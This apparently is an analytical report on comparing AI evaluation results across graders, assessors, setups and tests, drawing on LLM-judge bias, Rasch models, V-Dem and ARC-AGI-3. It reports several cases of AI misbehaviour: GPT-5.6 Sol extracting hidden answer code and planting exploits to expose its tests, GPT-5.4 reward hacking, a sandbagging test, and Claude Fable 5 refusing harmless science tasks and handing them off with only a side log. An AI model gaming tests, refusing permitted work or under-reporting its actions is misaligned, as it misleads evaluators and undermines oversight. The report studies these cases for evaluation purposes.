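*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which two AI graders reversed the ranking of two models. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers, but both graders scored it well below Qwen 2.5.

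| Gemma 3's estimated lead, in points (true lead +4.8) | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Separate error rates removed most of the bias, but the 95% interval for Mistral Large then ran from −63.5 to +52.8, which is too wide to be useful. That grader could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. PPI++, a different method, starts from the human scores and gives the AI grader less weight when it grades poorly. It got the direction right but overstated the lead. Gemma 4 underrated a model from its own family, so an evaluator can't assume the direction of the bias.

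Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's error rates for each system, and making a weaker claim if those rates are poor or clearly differ between systems. But error rates that look acceptable don't guarantee an accurate comparison. On maths questions, two models were almost exactly tied and the grader's error rates showed no clear difference between them, yet applying the same correction to both put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points.

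### Panels of graders

Using graders from several developers reduces the effect of each one's self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five graders from different families reduced the bias without removing it. But a panel provides less independent evidence than its size suggests if its members make the same mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right on more than 90% of the comparisons in one test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent graders:

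**number of graders / (1 + (number of graders − 1) × error correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4**

Two graders that are each wrong on 8% of answers would both be wrong on 0.64% of answers if their errors were independent, but on about 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. An evaluator can measure this correlation by marking each grader right or wrong on every answer in the human-scored sample.

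Counting every vote as separate evidence can also make a chance difference between two systems look real. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference was statistically significant in a test that counted each vote separately but not in one that counted each answer once.

Adding very different graders makes a panel more independent but not always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open-weight models to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent graders rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the panel of three. In Mikhailov and colleagues' test, no panel beat the best single grader. Preventing one developer's grader from deciding the result is a better reason to use a panel than improving accuracy.

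Barring graders from scoring their own developer's systems gives each system a different panel when every leading developer is in the comparison. A system then gains an advantage if its own developer's grader is harsh, because that grader doesn't score it. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, instead had graders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score every system. It then used a regression to estimate each grader's strictness, each system's failure rate and the extra leniency towards a grader's own family, which was modest. The regression uses one leniency figure for all three families, which may be too simple, since self-preference in Ansari and colleagues' medical test ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 positions.

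## Putting different assessors on one scale

Apollo Research is assessing OpenAI's models, and Accenture's evaluators are to work inside Anthropic. If Apollo's report is harsher than Accenture's, OpenAI's models may be more dangerous, or Apollo may be stricter. Several methods help to tell these explanations apart, and the cheapest is to train the assessors on the same examples.

### Shared training and example cases

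Assessors can separately score a handful of past cases, then compare their scores and discuss the differences. They write the agreed answers and the reasons for them into a guide, then score a second set of cases to see whether they disagree less. The second set has to be new because assessors may remember the answers to the first. When it tests models, the AI Security Institute similarly keeps the tasks it uses for elicitation separate from the ones it uses for the final score.

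Examples help most with borderline cases. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which government testing bodies from several countries judged whether AI agents had behaved safely. Annotators had trouble with questions such as whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. They also differed in how readily they answered "not applicable" instead of pass or fail.

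The way annotators mark doubtful tasks can by itself change a score. The trial defined the pass rate as passes divided by all tasks. If an agent clearly passes 40 of 100 tasks, clearly fails 40 and leaves 20 in doubt, an annotator who passes half of the doubtful ones reports 50%, while one who marks them all "not applicable" reports 40%. One line in a guide on how to mark doubtful tasks could remove this difference.

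Training doesn't remove every difference between assessors, though. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the group behind both exercises, reported in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) that its reviewers still found room for interpretation in detailed annotation guides, even within a single language. Assessors can also all learn the same mistake from their training, particularly if one organisation writes all the examples.

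### Linking scores through an anchor

An anchor is a system, answer or invented case that several assessors all score. Here assessor A has scored systems X and Y, and assessor B has scored Y and Z, which makes Y the anchor:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's scores | 60 | 50 | – |
| B's scores | – | 40 | 45 |
| B's scores on A's scale | – | 50 | 55 |

B scored Y 10 points lower than A did, so B seems to be 10 points harsher. Adding 10 to B's score for Z raises it from 45 to 55. Z's raw score was below the 50 that A gave Y, but its corrected score is above Y's and within 5 points of X's.

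The corrected score is less certain than an ordinary one because it combines three scores (B's for Z, and both assessors' for Y). If each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the error in Z's adjusted score is:

**√(5² + 5² + 5²) = √75 = 8.7 points**

With ten anchors, the errors in the estimated gap partly cancel:

**√(5² + 5²/10 + 5²/10) = √30 = 5.5 points**

Adding more anchors after that hardly helps. Even a hundred would leave an error of just over 5 points, because most of the error now comes from B's score for Z. Having someone score Z again would help more.

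Comparing X with Z also adds the error in X's own score. With one anchor, X's 5-point lead has an error of 10 points, so it is weak evidence that X is better. Longer chains of anchors add more error. If a third assessor, C, shares one system with B and none with A, converting C's scores to A's scale gives each an error of 11.2 points. It is therefore better for all assessors to score the same few anchors than for each to share one with the next assessor in a chain.

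An error in the link also shifts all of B's scores together. If B scored 20 companies and the correction is 7 points too high, those 20 stay in the right order, but several could wrongly rank above companies that A scored.

Open-weight models would make good anchors for model tests because evaluators can keep running the same version for years, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts itself. For grades of safety policies, an old version of a published policy would work as an anchor.

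### Testing whether severity is constant

Adding 10 points to all of B's scores assumes that B is equally harsh on every system. B may instead avoid high scores, as in this set of three anchors:

| | Weak system | Middling system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| B's score | 28 | 40 | 52 |
| Gap | 2 | 10 | 18 |

The average gap is still 10, but adding 10 to B's 52 gives 62, when A would give that system 70. A straight line (B's score = 10 + 0.6 × A's score) fits these scores better and converts Z's 45 to 58 instead of 55. Evaluators can only discover this if they choose weak and strong anchors as well as mid-range ones.

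They need several at each level, because chance can produce the same pattern. If every score has an error of 5 points, the 16-point difference between the largest and smallest gaps here has an error of 10 points.

The evaluator can also test whether B's severity is constant by leaving out one anchor at a time, estimating severity from the other nine, and using that estimate to predict A's score for the one left out. If severity is constant, the predictions should typically miss by about 7.5 points. Much larger misses suggest that one of the assessors favours particular systems. Assessors can also get stricter or more tired as they work, so it makes sense to have them rescore a few anchors at the end.

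### The many-facet Rasch model

Correcting one pair of assessors at a time becomes impractical when a dozen of them have scored overlapping sets of systems on many items. The many-facet Rasch model, which builds on the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimates everything at once. For an item that a system can pass or fail, the formula is:

**log(chance of a pass / chance of a fail) = system's quality − item's difficulty − assessor's severity**

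Severity is a positive number for a harsh assessor here, because the formula subtracts it. For ordered grades, the model compares each grade with the one below it and subtracts one more term for how hard that step is:

**log(chance of grade k / chance of grade k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − step k**

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the scores. Item response models use the same kind of calculation to estimate AI systems' abilities from test questions.

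If a system has a quality of 1 and an item has a difficulty of 0.5, an assessor with a severity of 0 would pass the system 62% of the time, and one with a severity of 1 would pass it 38% of the time. On an easier item with a difficulty of −2, the same assessors would pass the system 95% and 88% of the time. The stricter assessor's pass rate is 24 percentage points lower on the first item but only 7 points lower on the second, so adding a fixed number of points can't correct for severity on both.

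The model still needs overlap between assessors. If A has scored only X and Y, and B has scored only Z, you could raise both B's severity and Z's quality by 1 without changing any prediction. You can't tell from the data whether B is harsh or Z is bad, however many items B scores.

This basic version also has no term for leaning. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes a fuller version that divides the variation in scores into seven parts. Three come from the systems, the items and the raters, and the other four come from combinations of these, such as a rater being unusually harsh on one system or one item. Estimating the effects of these combinations requires much more overlap, which few AI evaluations have.

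### Invented cases

Evaluators who work inside rival companies usually can't score each other's systems, because the evidence is secret. Survey researchers had a similar problem because respondents rate only their own lives. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues addressed this with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented cases that everyone rates on the same scale they use for their own lives.

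A vignette for AI evaluators might describe a company that tests every model for hacking ability but lets its head of product overrule the result. If one assessor gives this company 50 and another gives it 40, the second is probably stricter, and neither has to reveal anything about a real company to make the comparison.

The method assumes that assessors understand each description in the same way and judge invented cases by the standard they use for real ones. The second assumption is doubtful for embedded evaluators, who may be tougher on an invented company than on one whose staff they work alongside. A short description also can't convey what an evaluator learns from months of reading internal records, so vignettes would probably work better for grades of written policies than for deep risk reviews.

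### How V-Dem compares experts on different countries

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) combines most of these methods on a large scale. It has recruited more than 5,000 experts to rate how democratic countries are, on questions such as how peaceful an election was. It aims for at least five experts on each question for each country, and most experts rate only the country they know best. One expert may call an election "somewhat" peaceful when another would say "not really", so differences between two countries' raw ratings would partly reflect differences between the experts who rated them.

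V-Dem uses an item response model to estimate where each expert draws the line between one answer and the next. Several kinds of overlap make this possible:

- Bridge raters answer the same questions over the same long period for more than one country. V-Dem has some 600 to 700 of them, and they cover 2.5 countries each on average.
- About 350 lateral raters have compared several countries on a single date, usually January 1, 2012.
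- Experts on the period before 1900 also rate about 20 later years, which other experts have rated too.
- Many experts rate vignettes, and the historical experts each rate several hundred identical ones.

V-Dem at first encouraged bridge raters to choose countries with very different histories, because this showed how each expert used the whole scale. It now directs them to countries that have few bridge raters. An AI evaluator also needs anchors that cover a wide range of quality and connect it to every other assessor.

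Even this many bridge raters weren't enough to make countries fully comparable, so V-Dem treats a run of years in which no expert changed a rating as a single year, which gives the bridge raters more weight in the model. It also assumes that experts' standards don't differ too widely. A few dozen evaluators of AI models will need such assumptions even more than V-Dem does with its thousands of experts.

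METR is the closest thing AI has to a bridge rater because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. But it has a broad role at Anthropic and is studying one training run at OpenAI, whereas V-Dem's bridge raters answer identical questions about each country. METR could usefully link the two companies' scores by grading both on a short common list of items, if each company's other evaluators used the same list.

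### When several institutes test the same model

If several laboratories test one model, differences in their scores must come from the testing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) tried this in its first joint exercise. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks, including school maths problems and a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

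| Institute | Maths, first result (%) | Maths, after debugging (%) | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The institutes shared their code and transcripts to find out why their maths results differed. The differences came from how their software extracted the final answer from the model's reply and from limits on the reply's length. Once they had dealt with these, the results nearly matched.

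In reading, the American team's score was 9.4 points above the British team's for the same model. The gap came from deliberate choices. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones.

A correction for severity would have worked badly here. The British institute's maths score was 1.6 points below the American institute's, but adding 1.6 points to its reading score would still leave that score 7.8 points behind. An institute can be harsh on one test and not on another if its prompts suit the second test better, so the institutes were right to look for the causes of the differences.

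The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends always using the same scoring rules and graders for the models being compared. Whether to use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose. To find out the most a model can do, an evaluator should use prompts that suit that model. By that standard, the American reading score is the best of the three, even though it is the furthest from the average.

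The guide doesn't cover tests of AI agents in depth, but the network plans to focus particularly on them in later guides, as the AI Security Institute reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The second exercise, in early 2025, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and each member then reviewed the answers in the languages its staff knew. The third, which Seah and colleagues describe, used a similar division of labour to test AI agents in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. The larger of two agents passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language.

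Different people scored most of the languages, so some of that range may come from differences in how strictly they scored. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's English annotations, which came close to giving the exercise an anchor. If every institute had separately scored the same English transcripts, the network could have estimated how strict each institute was and adjusted the scores in the other languages accordingly.

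Two AI graders scored every language, but they were too inconsistent to link the human scores across languages. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15% of tasks in one language and 36% in another. Both graders were usually more lenient than the humans but stricter in Mandarin. The scores aren't enough to tell whether the Mandarin annotators were unusually lenient or the graders behave differently in Mandarin.

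In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, called E and F, on two sets of hacking tasks. They started with a common set-up, then changed one setting at a time.

| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Adding instructions to reason in a structured way | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect, but the agents used far more tokens |
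| Doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens | Almost no extra successes |
| Raising the temperature, which makes replies more random | One model got worse and the other barely changed |

The key findings list Model F as the model that got worse, but the detailed results suggest it was Model E. Model E's average score on one set of tasks fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, so the names seem to be swapped in the key findings.

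These effects are mostly smaller than the gaps in the first exercise. That is not very surprising, because the first exercise compared whole set-ups, including the software that read the answers, while this one made single changes to a common set-up. The models also solved only about a tenth of the harder tasks to begin with, so a bad setting could not lower their scores on those tasks by much.

Shared materials can spread mistakes to every laboratory that uses them. The instructions for one task had the wrong name for a file the agent was supposed to open, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

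### Proficiency tests for evaluators

Medical and chemical laboratories have a more formal way to check their work, called proficiency testing. An organiser sends every laboratory a sample of the same material. Each laboratory measures it by its usual method and reports the result without seeing anyone else's, and the organiser compares the results with a reference value. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers. They often express a laboratory's performance as a z-score:

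**z = (laboratory's result − reference value) / allowed standard deviation**

A z-score between −2 and 2 usually counts as satisfactory, while the laboratory should investigate a score below −3 or above 3. If the reference value for the maths test had been 96% and the allowed standard deviation 1.5 points, Singapore's first result would have had a z-score of (89.9 − 96) / 1.5 = −4.1, and its corrected result a z-score of 0.1.

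The network's first exercise is the nearest AI equivalent to a proficiency test, but its teams met every week to coordinate testing and analysis. A proficiency test would have to collect each evaluator's results before the evaluators discussed them. Everyone would also need the same model version, numerical precision and hosting, which the network listed among the things that may change results.

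Choosing the reference value is the hardest part. It would be a mistake to use the average of all the laboratories' results, as organisers sometimes do, in a test of what a model can do. In the first exercise, the average reading score was 77.8, and using it as the reference would make the American team look the least accurate, although that team had got the best performance out of the model. It would be better to train a model to have a particular hidden skill or bad habit and see which evaluators find it. For risk reviews, the organiser could invent a company's records, plant some problems in them and count how many each evaluator reports.

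The tasks would also have to stay secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a programme that tests models on withheld data with common scoring, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The programme scores models rather than evaluators, but an organiser could borrow much of its design.

Two rounds would be useful, one in which evaluators use their own methods and one in which they all follow the same instructions. Gaps between their scores that disappear in the second round probably come from elicitation, while any that remain suggest errors in running or scoring the test. Evaluators may well try harder when they know they are being tested, so good results would show what they can do rather than what they usually do.

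### When the harsh assessor is right

The main objection to correcting scores for differences between assessors is that it can erase well-founded disagreement. An assessor who scores a company lower than others do may be applying a stricter standard or may have found a flaw the others missed. Raising the score is right in the first case, but in the second it discards the most valuable information.

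When V-Dem checked whether experts' backgrounds predicted their ratings, only country of origin did so consistently. Domestic experts rated their countries more harshly than foreign experts did. They may hold their own country to a higher standard, or they may know about abuses that foreigners haven't heard of. Embedded AI evaluators could also become harsher than outsiders just by learning how a company really works.

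Vignettes about invented companies can help because they give every assessor the same facts. Suppose assessor B is 10 points harsher than assessor A on real companies but only 2 points harsher on invented ones. The 2 points probably reflect a stricter standard and are safe to correct. The other 8 could come from what B knows about the real companies or from dislike of them, so someone should read B's reasons before changing the scores.

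Anchors also can't show which assessor's overall level is right. In the earlier example, you could lower A's scores by 10 instead of raising B's, which would give X 50, Y 40 and Z 45. The order is the same as before, but with a pass mark of 50, all three systems pass on A's scale and only X passes on B's. To choose between the scales, someone has to review the evidence on Y and decide what score it deserves.

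Statistical models that weight some assessors more than others raise a similar problem. V-Dem's model reduces the influence of experts who consistently diverge from others on the same cases. That is sensible when an expert is careless, but it would be harmful if four AI evaluators overlooked a serious weakness and the fifth kept finding it. A confirmed finding, such as a jailbreak that works, shouldn't be averaged.

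On questions that require judgement, V-Dem limits the harm from rating errors by having experts work separately and by publishing their individual ratings alongside its own estimates and their uncertainty. AI evaluators could similarly publish both raw and corrected scores if the companies let them. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked AI companies to allow and encourage evaluators to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees.

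## Putting different AI systems on one scale

An assessor who treats every AI system the same way can still rank them wrongly, because the same test can be harder for one model than for another of equal ability. Models differ in which prompts and tools suit them, how much they gain from a bigger budget, whether they have seen the questions before, and how readily they exploit a badly built test.

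### How the same test can be unequal

Much of the inequality comes from the harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompts and tools and controls what it remembers from one step to the next. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of compaction, a feature that condenses a long conversation so the model can keep working without losing track. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises with compaction than without it. A standard setup that omits compaction would probably lower GPT-5.5's score more than that of a model that had never learned to use it.

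Giving every model the same token budget can still favour one of them. In a hacking test by the AI Security Institute that OpenAI cites, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and results were still improving at the highest budget. Suppose one model, Alder, solves 40% of the tasks with the small budget and 44% with the large one, while another, Birch, solves 35% and 55%. An evaluator who tests only one budget will rank Alder first if it is the small one and Birch first if it is the large one.

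Evaluators sometimes don't have time to test every model equally thoroughly. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, ran Opus 5 on its newest test at only one level of reasoning effort because the testing window was short (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Opus 5 still set a record of 30.2%, but it might have scored higher at the maximum setting, as it did on the previous test in the series.

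Refusals can lower a model's score without reflecting its ability. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, because it mistook science questions for dangerous ones. It handed those tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through and recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in its answer. The evaluators found the switch in the log and reported results with and without the mixed tasks. Otherwise, they would have published the two models' combined score as Fable 5's.

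A model that was trained on a test's answers, or can find them online during the test, will look better than it is. Practice with the test's format may also help, even if the questions are new. Anthropic hadn't explained Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder considered targeted training a plausible reason and reported that independent tests suggested smaller gains.

Cheating can also inflate a model's score. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking. A model with the same ability that didn't reward hack would have received the lower estimate from the start.

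Sandbagging, the opposite of cheating, means deliberately doing badly. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by giving it reason to think that a high score might block its release or lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge. It still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. The result is reassuring about GPT-5.5, but would be less reassuring about a model that was better at hiding its suspicions.

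### One setup for all or the best setup for each

An evaluator can run every model on one shared setup or give each model the setup that suits it best. ARC Prize now does both on the test introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Humans can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

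ARC Prize's "standard harness" gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" instead uses the developer's own memory features, such as keeping the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacting long conversations.

The choice changes which model comes first:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
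| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Most of these figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the results ARC Prize released on December 4. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz gave 79% for Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, which leads to the same ranking. Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results* and is presumably for the adapted setup, since it is so far above the standard score. Claude leads by 11 points on the standard setup and trails by 2 on the adapted one. Gemini looks far behind in one column and level with Claude in the other.

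OpenAI had been criticizing the standard setup since the summer. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

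ARC Prize replied that standardised testing without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. But The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked features OpenAI's rivals already had. If it had, the setup was equal only in that every model got the same software. Even a minimal setup favours models that happen to take good notes.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort:

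| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapted score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapted cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Reasoning effort barely affected the score with the adapter, but it changed the score by 45 points on the standard setup, where a little reasoning did worse than none. An evaluator who tested every model at low effort for fairness would have badly underrated this one. The adapter also cost less at every effort level, so its higher scores didn't come from spending more.

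OpenAI advertised the 99.9% score, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the company had used it to announce the age of artificial general intelligence. The bigger danger is in comparing scores over time. ARC Prize's results list shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column, less than two months apart. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement, but more than a third of the apparent gain came from changing the setup.

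The adapted score is more useful to product buyers, because the product will run with those features switched on, and to people worried about misuse, because an attacker will use whatever works best. The standard score is more useful for finding out how much a model can do with little help, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to pass with that little help.

Evaluators who test each model in its best setup have no obvious limit on how much help to give it, though. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra with a sandbox where it could write and run its own code. For one maze game, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and track moving patrols. ARC Prize warned that these results describe the model and its tools together, and that the human testers had no such tools.

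### Comparing scores from different tests

Evaluators often need to compare models that have taken different tests. A raw score is no use for this, because 50% on a hard test may be better than 70% on an easy one. Item response theory, which exam boards use for the same purpose, separates a model's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

**P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))**

Here P is the chance of passing a question, θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its sharpness. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. Sharpness is how quickly P rises as ability passes that point, so a sharp question separates models just below its difficulty from those just above it well. If a is 1, this is the Rasch model from the previous section without the term for an assessor's severity.

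The formula describes a single question, but it also works for a whole test if the questions are about equally hard. Turned round, it gives the ability behind a score:

**θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P)) / a**

Suppose a is 1 for two tests. Alder scores 70% on a test of difficulty 0, and a third model, Cedar, scores 50% on a test of difficulty 1.5. Alder's ability is 0 + ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Cedar's is 1.5 + ln(0.5/0.5) = 1.5. Cedar has the lower raw score but is the abler model. The formula can also fill in the tests they didn't take:

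| | Test of difficulty 0 | Test of difficulty 1.5 | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 70% | 34% (predicted) | 0.85 |
| Cedar | 82% (predicted) | 50% | 1.50 |

You also need a decent estimate of the sharpness. If the easier test's sharpness were only 0.5, Alder's 70% would imply an ability of 0.85/0.5 = 1.69, and Alder would be ahead.

The formula also explains why tests become less useful as models improve. With a sharpness of 1, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to a gain in ability of 0.04, while a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.70. One mislabelled question in a hundred could therefore greatly change the estimated gap between two excellent models, and a score of 100% corresponds to no finite ability. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a test can look very reliable on average but be almost useless for the strongest models, which are usually the ones people care about.

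Ten models on ARC Prize's list, for example, have exactly the same score on ARC-AGI-1, 98.5%, so nobody could tell them apart using that test alone. Their scores on ARC-AGI-2, another of ARC Prize's older tests but a harder one, range from 89.2% to 95.8%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Estimating the difficulty of 1.5 in the example requires at least one model that has taken both tests. Otherwise, nobody could tell which test was harder. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, links tests through models that have taken several of them. These models serve the same purpose as anchors do for human assessors.

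Suppose Birch scores 88% on the easier test, which gives it an ability of 1.99, and 62% on the harder one. Since ln(0.62/0.38) is 0.49, the harder test must have a difficulty of 1.99 − 0.49 = 1.50. This difficulty puts Cedar on the same scale as Alder, although they have no test in common.

Epoch AI finds the model abilities, test difficulties and test sharpness values that together best fit the published scores from dozens of tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Equal gaps are meant to represent equal gains, but ratios between scores have no meaning. An index like this can track progress for years after its original tests have become too easy.

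An inaccurate score for a linking model can distort the scale. If Birch had seen some of the easier test's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 75%, its true ability is 1.10, the harder test's difficulty is 1.10 − 0.49 = 0.61, and Cedar's ability is also 0.61. Alder, at 0.85, is then better than Cedar, but Birch's contamination has reversed their order, and no one could detect the error from those two models' scores alone. One bad score does much less harm when there are many linking models, but leaked questions tend to reach many models at once.

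Mixing scores from different setups causes the same kind of error. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 would produce very different estimates of the test's difficulty, so the choice between them would change the estimated ability of every model that relies on the test for its link to the scale.

The links between tests also get weaker at the frontier, because new models score close to 100% on the old tests and old models often score close to zero on the new ones, so few models have informative scores on both. Developers make this worse when they publish mainly their favorable scores, because the missing results aren't a random sample.

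The most basic assumption behind a single scale is that one number can describe a model's ability. On ARC Prize's list, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and are two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but they score 2.55% and 72.44%, respectively, on ARC-AGI-3. They may differ in some skill that only the third test requires, or their setups may have differed. In either case, a formula with one ability value per model will fit at least one of those scores badly. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a version with an extra term for a model that does unusually well on one question, perhaps because the model memorised it. But distinguishing that effect from luck requires repeated attempts at the same question.

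The index is still probably much better than any single test for measuring large differences, such as a year of progress. For small differences, the choice of models matters a lot, as it did in METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic.

### The model METR couldn't measure

METR's time horizon is closely related to item response theory. Task difficulty is measured by how long a skilled person needs, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR runs the same tasks with a small set of reusable setups, which makes the time horizon one of the better comparisons between companies' models.

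In June 2026, METR (2026) tried it on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with that type of setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. METR got three very different results, depending on what it did with the cheating:

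| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure would put it far ahead of both.

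A smaller invented case shows how the rule for scoring cheating can change which system ranks higher. On 100 tasks, Alder solves 40 without cheating, fails 30 without cheating and cheats on 30. Birch never cheats and solves 50. Alder scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (40/70) if the evaluator discards the tasks where it cheated. Birch, at 50%, ranks higher only under the first rule.

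METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants the job done properly, but it may underestimate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Discarding the attempts is not neutral, because it removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. This is why the interval in that row extends to more than a year of non-stop work.

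METR published all three numbers, explained why it considered none of them robust, and gave a judgement in words. It thought GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

That was a good way to handle a failed measurement, but the judgement is weaker than a measurement would have been. METR based it on the long-term trend in AI, which is weak evidence of whether a particular model is above that trend, and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the company under review. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR did not change its conclusions as a result.

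Cheating also makes it harder to compare models' honesty. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported so much open misbehaviour, and said it might worry more about a later model that showed much less. A model with a clean record could be more honest than GPT-5.6 Sol or better at avoiding detection. METR believes that prompts and exact task wording affect how often models cheat, so two evaluators could get different rates from the same model.

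### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed questions to leak. Visitors type whatever they like, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A formula much like the one above turns the votes into ratings. The gap between two models' ratings determines how often each should win.

In April 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that competition on Arena was unfair, partly because some large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The researchers identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4. They also found that Arena showed closed models to voters more often than open ones and removed them less often. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data from Arena's votes and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight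 models together had received 29.7%. In their experiments, training on such data improved results on Arena-style questions by up to 112% in relative terms. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome.

Arena's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. They said they had been open about private testing since March 2024, that any developer could submit more models, and that one company's decision to test more was not unfair to another. They refused to publish scores for unreleased models because, they said, nobody else could check them. But they were willing to consider showing models to voters more evenly, and said they would change how they paired them.

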